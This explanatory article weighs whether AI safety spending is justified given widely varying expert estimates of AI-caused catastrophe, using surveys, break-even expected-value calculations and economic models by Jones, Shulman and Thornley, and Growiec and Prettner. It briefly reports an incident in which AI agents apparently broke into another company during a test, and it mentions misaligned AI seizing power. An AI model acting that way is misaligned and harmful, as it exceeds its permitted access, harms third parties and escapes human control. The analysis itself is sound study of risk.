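# Whether investment in AI safety is justified when experts disagree about the risk

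## The argument for investment and the spread of expert estimates

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the money, staff, computing power or time that people spend to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. It supports, for example, research on making these systems follow their operators' intentions, and tests for dangerous abilities before a company releases a product. Part of the case for this investment concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. No such catastrophe has happened. A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause one is informally called p(doom).

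Experts' estimates of p(doom) range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks the event is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A government, company or donor setting a safety budget must still choose an amount, even if that amount is zero.

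### The argument in four premises

The case for spending can be set out as follows:

1. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe is not negligible.
2. The loss would be vast.
3. Spending on safety lowers the probability or the severity of the catastrophe.
4. The gain exceeds the cost, where the cost includes what the same money could do elsewhere.

If all four hold, the investment is worth making. The dispute among experts bears most directly on premise 1, but that premise alone does not settle whether to invest. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain because no method could ever control a superhuman machine should reject premise 3, and so has no reason to fund research on control. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may accept the whole argument if the research is cheap and works. Premise 2 is fairly secure if the event is extinction. It is less secure if the event is a permanent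 loss of power, which some people who work on these risks would not count as a catastrophe if human values survived it. Premise 4 compares the investment with other uses of the same resources, since a donor could buy vaccines with the money and a company could assign the same engineers to its products.

The usual way to combine the premises is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 5% probability. The expected loss is $50 billion. A research programme that lowers the probability to 4% removes 20% of the existing risk, which is its relative risk reduction, and has an expected gain of $10 billion. Suppose a second expert puts the risk at 0.05% but accepts the same relative reduction. The expected gain is then $100 million. If the programme costs $50 million, its expected gain exceeds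 its cost on both estimates, although they differ by a factor of 100. These numbers are invented, and $1 trillion is far too low a figure for human extinction. The calculation also doesn't show whether another use of the $50 million would do more good.

Unlike safety investment, restricting AI development through a ban, a pause or a speed limit means losing, at least for a time, whatever the restricted systems would have contributed to medicine, science or output. If a restriction achieved the same 20% reduction and cost $5 billion in lost output, its benefits would exceed its cost on the first expert's figure but fall far short on the second's. Expert disagreement can therefore leave the decision about restrictions open even when it does not change the decision about safety investment. Safety investment, as used here, does not by itself include halting development, so an argument for investment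 is not enough to justify a halt.

### What the surveys found

The longest-running evidence on premise 1 comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled authors at leading AI venues since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five large conferences or in one journal. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after the project removed those it had invited by mistake.

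The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median was 5% in the 2023 round, whose main report is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also records a median of 5% in 2016 and 2022, for a slightly different question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Although the median doubled between 2023 and 2024, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a modest shift of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

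Neither average shows how widely individual answers vary. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reexamined the answers of the 1,321 researchers who responded to the main question in 2023 and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. He compared them with the answers of 241 AI language models, whose answers cluster tightly around 10%. He does not regard the models' agreement as independent evidence, since it plausibly reflects an average of what people have written on the subject.

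From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and debated them in stages, with incentives both to be accurate and to persuade. Some were specialists in a particular risk, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accuracy on shorter-range questions. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

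The institute put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in May and June 2026. According to the Greek outlet Insider.gr, which relayed a Bloomberg article, the experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. The experts' median for 2100 was about twice the superforecasters', compared with more than five times in 2022. The two exercises drew on different experts, so the change may not reflect anyone changing their mind.

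Medians of large groups also understate how much two informed people can disagree. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people it had picked because they disagreed. The concerned group, all domain experts, predicted a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, more than 160 times the 0.12% predicted by the sceptical group, who were mostly superforecasters.

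People who work professionally on existential risk give even higher estimates. In February, before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who allowed their answers to be published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

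In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI causes extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a short Swedish summary of the poll, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group declined to give an estimate because they thought too little is known. An average would leave out this last group, although its position is substantive and someone setting a budget might well share it.

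### Why the figures are not like for like

These estimates differ in almost every way that could matter, so they are not competing measurements of the same quantity.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors at AI venues | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | No end date | 10% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts (29); superforecasters (88) | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
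| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts; superforecasters | Deaths of at least 10% of humanity, from AI | By 2100 | 5%; 2.4% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or comparable loss of control, from AI | Before 2050 | Not given by Omni |

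The estimates are hard to compare, first because they cover different events. Disempowerment without extinction can make up most of a person's estimate. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The summit question also did not mention AI, so its 25% includes nuclear war and engineered plagues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower threshold, counting a loss of $100 billion as "catastrophic". Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

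The period an estimate covers matters as much. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade exceeds 10%. His figure is similar to the AI Impacts median, but his claim is much stronger because it covers only extinction, and only within ten years instead of all time.

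Estimates may also differ because the samples differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University, using an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The audience's median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. The organisers had also added a bracketed remark about "unimpeded" development to the question. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

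Most of the survey questions don't specify what people will do about the danger, so respondents make their own assumptions. A forecaster who expects governments and companies to spend heavily on safety, and to succeed, may answer 2%, while another who expects the same dangers but no such effort may answer 20%. The 2% would be a poor reason to cut safety spending, because it depends on that spending. A budget-setter needs to know how much the investment would change the risk, which can't be worked out from a single unconditional estimate.

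Some evidence suggests that forecasters do reason this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some LEAP members doubted a catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to bring protective rules. The institute also asked for estimates under two assumptions about the speed of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will advance. The institute did not ask the panel for estimates under high and low safety spending, which would have been more useful here.

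### Criticism of the surveys

Critics have objected to the AI Impacts surveys in particular, both for who responds and for what they are asked. Whether to trust anyone's probability for an unprecedented event is a separate question, which belongs with the discussion of methods for combining such probabilities.

Nine in ten invited researchers did not reply, so those who did may be unusual. Even if researchers who see a risk of at least 10% were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, the 51% in the sample would still correspond to about 26% of everyone on the mailing list. The direction of any bias is also unclear. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from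 the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that the 2023 survey's wording may have leaned towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that every respondent who finished the survey was asked two differently worded questions about outcomes of this kind. Of the four versions used, three produced a median of 5% in 2023 and one a median of 10%. This is a fair answer to the complaint that one loaded sentence produced the result. It is weaker evidence that the answers are stable in general, and another part of the same survey series gives reason to doubt that they are. In the 2024 round, the researchers surveyed put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but gave 2098 when asked when every occupation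 would be open to automation. These answers are 56 years apart, although the two milestones sound nearly equivalent.

Errors can also arise when survey answers are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first misreported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after a critic objected, as the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows.

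*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that asking researchers for a probability treats them as having special access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks are. It also notes that the organisation behind the AI Impacts survey focuses on existential risk. The team's own survey, conducted in June and July 2024, asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 responses from people who had published AI papers, a response rate of 7.6%. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for the effect on jobs, though no worry dominated. A further 4% named the alignment and control of AI systems, which the team counted separately from existential risk.

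This result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because the open question allows only one answer, and a researcher may put a 10% chance on human extinction while worrying most about the false information that AI already spreads. The finding does undermine the impression, which headlines about the 10% median can easily give, that the profession lives in fear of extinction. The survey also has weaknesses, several of them acknowledged in the paper: people chose whether to take part, the questionnaire was in English only, and more than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

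A weakness of all three surveys is their age. AI Impacts and O'Donovan's team gathered their answers in 2024, and LEAP closed its round on 10 June 2026. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The surveys can't show whether that incident changed anyone's estimate.

### Agreement on safety research

A budget-setter does not need experts to agree on the probability if they agree on what to do about it. They come fairly close to agreeing that there should be more AI safety research. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more of it, while 51% put the risk at 10% or above. If both questions reached the same mix of researchers, at least a fifth of the sample put the risk below 10% and still wanted more safety research.

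*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already reported that 68% of machine-learning researchers said the field should prioritize safety more than it did at the time, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey.

The survey results give the four-premise argument some support, but less than the percentages suggest. The 2021 questionnaire described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. A researcher who never thinks about extinction could want more of that because unreliable software is a nuisance and sometimes a danger. The answers also don't show how much more safety research respondents wanted. "More than today" could mean a small increase on a small base, and respondents did not have to name anything they would give up in exchange. The surveys therefore support the view that safety research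 deserves more attention than it gets, but they provide almost no evidence about premise 4.

High estimates of the risk also don't necessarily lead people to favor more money for technical research. The summit's attendees, whose median estimate was 25%, rated whether the community that works on existential risk should put more or less of its resources into the danger that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, seizes power. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was −0.14, and almost all of the lean toward less came from those who expect human-level AI later. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields that most deserved significantly more resources; advocacy and policy work ranked higher. These answers concern how a community that already spends heavily on these risks should change its spending. A finance ministry that starts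 from a much lower level could share the attendees' concerns and reasonably choose differently.

The agreement on funding research does not extend to the speed of development. AI Impacts asked the same population which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the 2024 round, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share that preferred a much slower pace had grown only from 5% to 9% since the previous round.

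## Expected value and the probability at which spending pays

### The break-even probability

The expected gain from a safety programme is the probability of catastrophe (p) multiplied by the programme's relative risk reduction (r) and by the loss if the catastrophe happens (L). The programme is worth its cost (C) when

p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C ÷ (r × L). If the actual risk is higher than this, the programme gains more than it costs.

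Because the expected gain is proportional to p, the expected gain from a fixed programme depends on the average probability and not on how widely experts disagree. Suppose a finance minister gives equal weight to two advisers, one of whom puts the risk at 10% and the other at 0.1%. Her average is 5.05%, so a programme that removes 1% of the risk has the same expected gain for her as for a minister whose advisers all say 5.05%. The average can be far from the typical answer. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. Anyone who gives every respondent equal weight should use the mean as p, though the respondents may not all deserve equal weight.

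This result holds only if the programme works equally well whichever adviser is right. Suppose the adviser who says 10% also believes that no research could control the machines, while the adviser who says 0.1% thinks the programme would remove 1% of the risk. The minister's expected cut in risk is then 0.0005 percentage points, about a hundredth of the earlier figure. The minister should average p × r across the advisers, since experts who disagree about the danger often disagree about the remedy too.

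### An example for the United States

To use the formula, a government must estimate L, which requires putting a monetary value on lives. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount at which they value averting one expected death. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies base this figure on estimates of what people will pay to lower their chance of dying within the year by a small amount, often about 1 in 10,000. Researchers either ask people directly or study their behaviour, such as their spending on smoke alarms and the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to avert one expected death.

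The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. At a more cautious $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost $3,400 trillion, more than 100 times the country's annual output. A $100 billion programme would pay for itself by averting 10,000 expected deaths. To do that, it would have to lower each person's chance of dying by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000.

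The probability of catastrophe at which the programme breaks even depends on what share of the risk it removes. The last column of the table shows a smaller catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population.

| Share of the risk removed by $100 billion | Break-even probability if everyone dies | Break-even probability if a tenth die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 29% |
| 1% | 0.29% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 0.029% | 0.29% |

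If the programme removes 10% of the risk, spending is justified on almost any estimate in the surveys. Even the estimate of 0.12% by 2100 from the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration is four times the threshold. If the programme removes 1%, the 2022 tournament superforecasters' median estimate for extinction, 0.38%, is just above the threshold, and the sceptical group's estimate is below it. If it removes 0.1%, the 3% estimate from the tournament's AI experts barely justifies spending. Survey estimates of the risk and plausible guesses about r, the share of the risk removed, both vary by large factors, and an error in either has the same effect on the answer.

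The comparison favours the programme in two ways. First, the AI Impacts median of 10% includes permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, whereas the loss in the example consists entirely of deaths. Second, the tournament's estimates run to 2100, and governments give less weight to later benefits. If the deaths would occur 50 years from now, a discount rate of 3% a year divides their present value by more than four and raises the threshold in the middle row to about 1.3%, well above the superforecasters' figure. However, the example also understates the programme's benefits because it ignores everyone outside the United States.

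The same formula applies to restrictions on AI development. A slowdown that lost $3 trillion of output, about a tenth of what the United States produces in a year, and removed 10% of the risk would break even if the risk were about 0.9%. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the $100 billion programme would be justified if it removed 1% of the risk, but this slowdown would not be, even though it removes ten times as much risk.

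### The best amount to spend

A budget that passes the break-even test may still be too large or too small. The first dollars usually fund the most promising work and later ones achieve less, so spending should stop when the next dollar no longer repays itself, well before total cost equals total gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result for information security, which holds under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the probability of a breach. The best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss and is often far smaller. If this limit held for AI catastrophe, a 0.38% risk of losing $3,400 trillion would cap spending at roughly $4.8 trillion. A $100 billion programme is far below that cap, but the limit is a useful check on larger proposals.

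In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford University, tries to find the best amount for the United States. Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The country lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people cut back their economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, a sacrifice of similar size might be worthwhile. Jones calls the comparison suggestive but notes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Some of the loss also came from illness and disrupted trade rather than from protective measures.

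He then turns to the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, this works out at about 5% of income a year. But the sum is what people would pay to remove the risk completely, and no programme can promise that, so Jones needs a relation between spending and risk. In a form equivalent to his, it is

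risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate. The share of GDP spent each year is s, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of money would bring it below 0.5%.

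The planner in the model cares only about people alive today. She raises spending until the last dollar does as much good by improving their chances of survival as it would if they consumed it. In the baseline case, she spends 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, and the risk falls to 0.67%. Optimal spending drops to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5% or if a life is worth $5 million, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

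The model also has a threshold level of risk below which the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar does not repay itself. As s rises from zero, the risk initially falls at a rate of δ₀ × φ × T × ln(1 ÷ (1 − ξ)), or 3.47 × δ₀ with the baseline figures. Jones values the life at stake at about 120 times a year's consumption per head. His figure is lower than the 180 or so that $10 million would imply because a 40-year-old will have only 30 more years to lose when the danger arrives in ten years, and because he discounts the result slightly. Spending is worthwhile if 3.47 × δ₀ × 120 is greater than 1, which puts the threshold at a risk of about 0.24% over the decade. Jones's simplification, which replaces the logarithm with ξ, gives 0.33%.

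These results are hard to reconcile with the break-even rule. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, and this spending removes only a third of it. The budget therefore exceeds the whole expected loss, far above Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods, so his calculation includes the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost raises the threshold tenfold, to about 2.4%, or 3.3% with the simplification. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best amount to spend would then be zero.

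This correction weakens the case for spending several percent of GDP but has little bearing on smaller programmes. Jones's baseline makes the pessimistic assumption that spending a full year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. For a $100 billion programme, that implies removing about 0.1% of the risk, the top row of the table above. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". That is right if the risk is at least 0.3% and the money removes 1% of it. At his baseline effectiveness, the risk would have to exceed 2%. Jones assumed that effectiveness, and there is no data to check it against because nobody has ever spent a year's GDP on AI safety. The first $100 billion also may not follow the same curve as the later trillions. It would remove more risk than the curve implies if researchers have cheap, neglected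 ideas to pursue.

### Deciding without knowing which figures are right

To account for his uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each figure at random from a range. The ranges included 0% to 2% for the risk, 0% to 100% for the share of that risk that spending could remove, and $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%. When he widened the range for the risk to 0% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of draws in which it was zero fell to 13%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones concluded that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He also writes in the abstract of his published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

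The simulations use the same units as the baseline case, so the true averages are probably much lower and zeros more common. They still raise the question, common to all models of this kind, of whether a cautious government has a one-in-three reason to spend nothing if the best amount is zero in a third of the draws.

It does not, because the planner in each draw knows all the figures, while a real government has to choose one amount without knowing which draw is true. Suppose the first dollar returns nothing in a third of the draws and $3 in the others. Its average return is $2, so the government should spend it, despite a one-in-three chance of wasting it. Buying fire insurance is similar, since the premium turns out to be wasted in most years. The average of 8.1% is not the right budget for an uncertain government either, because it averages the choices of planners who could each adjust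 their spending to facts the government doesn't have.

The same averaging can settle whether to spend anything when the planner pays for every year. Across all of Jones's ranges, the first dollar returns on average about 50 cents if the risk lies between 0% and 2%, and about $2.60 if it lies between 0% and 10%. A government that accepts Jones's other figures should therefore spend nothing under the narrower range and something under the wider one, even though zero is still the best amount in many individual draws from the wider range. As with the fixed programme, this decision depends only on the average risk, here 1% or 5%. The spread of the risk affects how much to spend beyond the first dollar, because returns diminish at a different rate in each draw.

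### A programme costed item by item

Jones describes spending in the abstract, whereas Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask whether a particular set of measures to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI passes the ordinary cost-benefit test of US agencies. The measures include prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they price add up to about $320 billion, including about $300 billion for defence against pandemics and up to $10 billion for AI.

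*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, to calculate a combined risk of about 1.85% for the next decade. It then assumes that a prevention programme would lower this risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, and Americans are as exposed as everyone else, that reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

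They deliberately value those lives in a way that is unfavourable to the programme. They use $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, and count all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, discounted at 7% a year. The benefit still comes to $646 billion, of which $517 billion, about 80%, goes to Americans already alive. With the cut of 0.5 points that they think more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the cost. If the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate are used as well, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

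Some cautious assumptions leave a smaller margin between benefit and cost. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley repeat the calculation with a value of $100,000 for each year of healthy life, a measure closer to those that health economists use. The 0.1-point cut is then worth $412 billion, barely more than its $400 billion cost. At $50,000 per year, a threshold that researchers in the United States often cite, the full programme would have to cut the risk by more than 0.1 points to justify its cost.

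The size of the cut is a judgment, as they acknowledge. To support it, they ask the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds that differ in whatever is uncertain about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That would be about 5% of the total risk on Ord's estimates. A sceptic who thinks the total risk is a tenth as large, but accepts that the programme would cut it by 5%, would put the benefit at about $65 billion and reject the programme as a whole.

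Shulman and Thornley estimate a single reduction in risk for all three dangers together, so their argument supports AI spending only indirectly. If nearly all of that reduction came from the pandemic measures, the total could pass the test even if the AI research contributed nothing. By their method, $10 billion spent on AI research would pass on its own if it reduced risk by at least about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's figure implies an AI risk of about 1% over the decade, in which case the research would have to remove only about 0.15% of that risk. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly, implies a risk of roughly 0.05% over the decade, in which case the research would have to remove about 3% of it. The AI research may well be a better investment than the rest of the programme, but only evidence about the research itself could establish that.

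### How much risk faster growth would justify

All the calculations so far assume that AI development goes ahead. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether it should. They consider transformative AI, defined as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do, and suppose it eventually takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals are compatible with human welfare, the economy grows at 30% a year in their baseline case; if not, everyone dies immediately. Without a takeover, growth continues at 1.75% and AI poses no existential risk.

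Suppose a planner who wants to maximise human welfare must choose between slow growth and fast growth that carries a probability p of immediate extinction. Let W₀ be total discounted welfare with slow growth and W₁ the total with fast growth and no disaster. If extinction has a value of zero, the expected value of fast growth is (1 − p) × W₁. The largest risk the planner will tolerate is the one that makes the two options equal, p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁, which is 0.28% in the baseline case.

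Nearly all the survey medians for AI catastrophe are above 0.28%, including the superforecasters' 0.38%. Taken at face value, the baseline is an argument against building transformative AI until it is much safer. But the result depends heavily on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit, but if it is greater than 1, welfare approaches a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner use 1.5 in the baseline case, in line with most of the empirical estimates they cite.

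| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Largest tolerable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The tolerable risk varies far more across the last three rows than most expert estimates of p(doom) do. Two planners who both put the risk at 5% would make opposite decisions if one used a coefficient of 1 and the other used 1.5. Disagreement about the value of growth can therefore matter more to the decision about restricting AI than disagreement about the danger.

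The result also depends on the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value. Growiec and Prettner set this level at bare subsistence, and the tolerable risks they report imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times higher, which would mean a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. Someone that far above subsistence already has nearly all the welfare that consumption can provide, so faster growth would add almost nothing. If current consumption were 50 times subsistence, the baseline formula would give a tolerable risk of about 9%. The 0.28% figure should therefore not be treated as a safety standard.

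Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk if development can't be stopped. They set the coefficient at 1 here, which makes her more willing to gamble. She would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, she would give up about 25% with the other baseline figures, and at least 10% with any of the growth and discount rates they tried. They conclude from these figures that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

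The conclusion may be correct, but the percentages are a poor guide for setting a budget. The planner pays out of an economy that grows by 30% a year, so the eighth of consumption she keeps in the 10% case would equal all of today's consumption after about eight years. Her payment also removes the risk entirely. A finance ministry has to pay from current income for research that might remove a small part of the risk, so the break-even formula is more useful to it than the planner's willingness to pay.

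### Weak points of the method

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks and modest sums. Few people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Even the $100,000 that Jones derives for a 1% risk is more than an average year's income. Each further dollar is harder to give up, so the price people will pay per unit of risk must fall as the sums grow. Jones's model accounts for part of this effect, since a dollar matters more in it as consumption falls, but it still starts from a price observed for much smaller risks.

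The objection is much weaker against the $100 billion programme. Nobody has to pay the absurd-looking sum of $3,400 trillion. The programme costs about $300 per American and breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of death by 1 in 34,000, which is smaller than the risks researchers use to estimate the value of a statistical life. Using the method this way is standard as long as the programme is small compared with national income, but not when the proposal is to spend 5% or 15% of GDP.

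Ordinary safety measures also differ from AI safety spending because they prevent separate deaths. A road barrier saves a few people each year, whereas an existential catastrophe could kill everyone at once. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity may have reason to be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths, because the species can survive individual deaths if people have children. If so, adding up what each person would pay for their own safety undervalues protection against extinction.

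*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people and ignores the incentives it might have to help them. The criticism applies most clearly to Growiec and Prettner, who define their one-off risk as the probability of misalignment and assume that extinction follows at once. If a misaligned system would destroy humanity only half the time, the tolerable probability of misalignment would be twice as high. The objection does not apply to the break-even formula if p is the probability of the catastrophe itself, as it is in most of the surveys, because respondents have presumably already allowed for the chance that a misaligned system does no harm.

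The $100 billion example and Jones's baseline give no weight to people who have not been born, but the other two calculations do. About a fifth of the $646 billion in Shulman and Thornley's estimate goes to Americans who are not yet alive, and Growiec and Prettner's planner adds up discounted human welfare over an unlimited future. Jones also tests a version of his model that adds just one future generation, as large as the present population, and values each of its members at twice a current life because newborns have more years ahead of them. This triples the loss and raises the best amount to spend from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

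Many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on it. Applying the idea consistently would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk, and voters would not support that. Shulman and Thornley would instead have governments count citizens' own concern for the future, measured by what citizens are willing to pay. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which could fund projects such as refuges where a few survivors might rebuild civilisation.

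For anyone who already puts the risk at several percent, the dispute over future generations matters little, because the $100 billion programme is worth its cost without counting them if it removes 1% of the risk. The dispute matters more to sceptics, because counting one extra generation, as Jones does, would lower the programme's break-even probability from 0.29% to about 0.1%. The sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12%, which would then be just above the threshold instead of below it.

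## Combining conflicting estimates, and whether to rely on them

The break-even rule takes one probability, so a budget-setter who consults several experts has to combine their estimates into one number, which statisticians call pooling. The usual pooling methods can give very different answers from the same estimates, because each is based on a different assumption about why the experts disagree.

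### Three ways to pool

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their arithmetic mean, the sum divided by five, is about 23%. Their median, the middle figure, is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. Multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability gives about 6%.

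*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this third method as an ordinary average of log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as that from 1% to 10%, and both 0% and 100% are infinitely far away. Differences between very small probabilities can therefore change this average substantially while barely changing the arithmetic mean.

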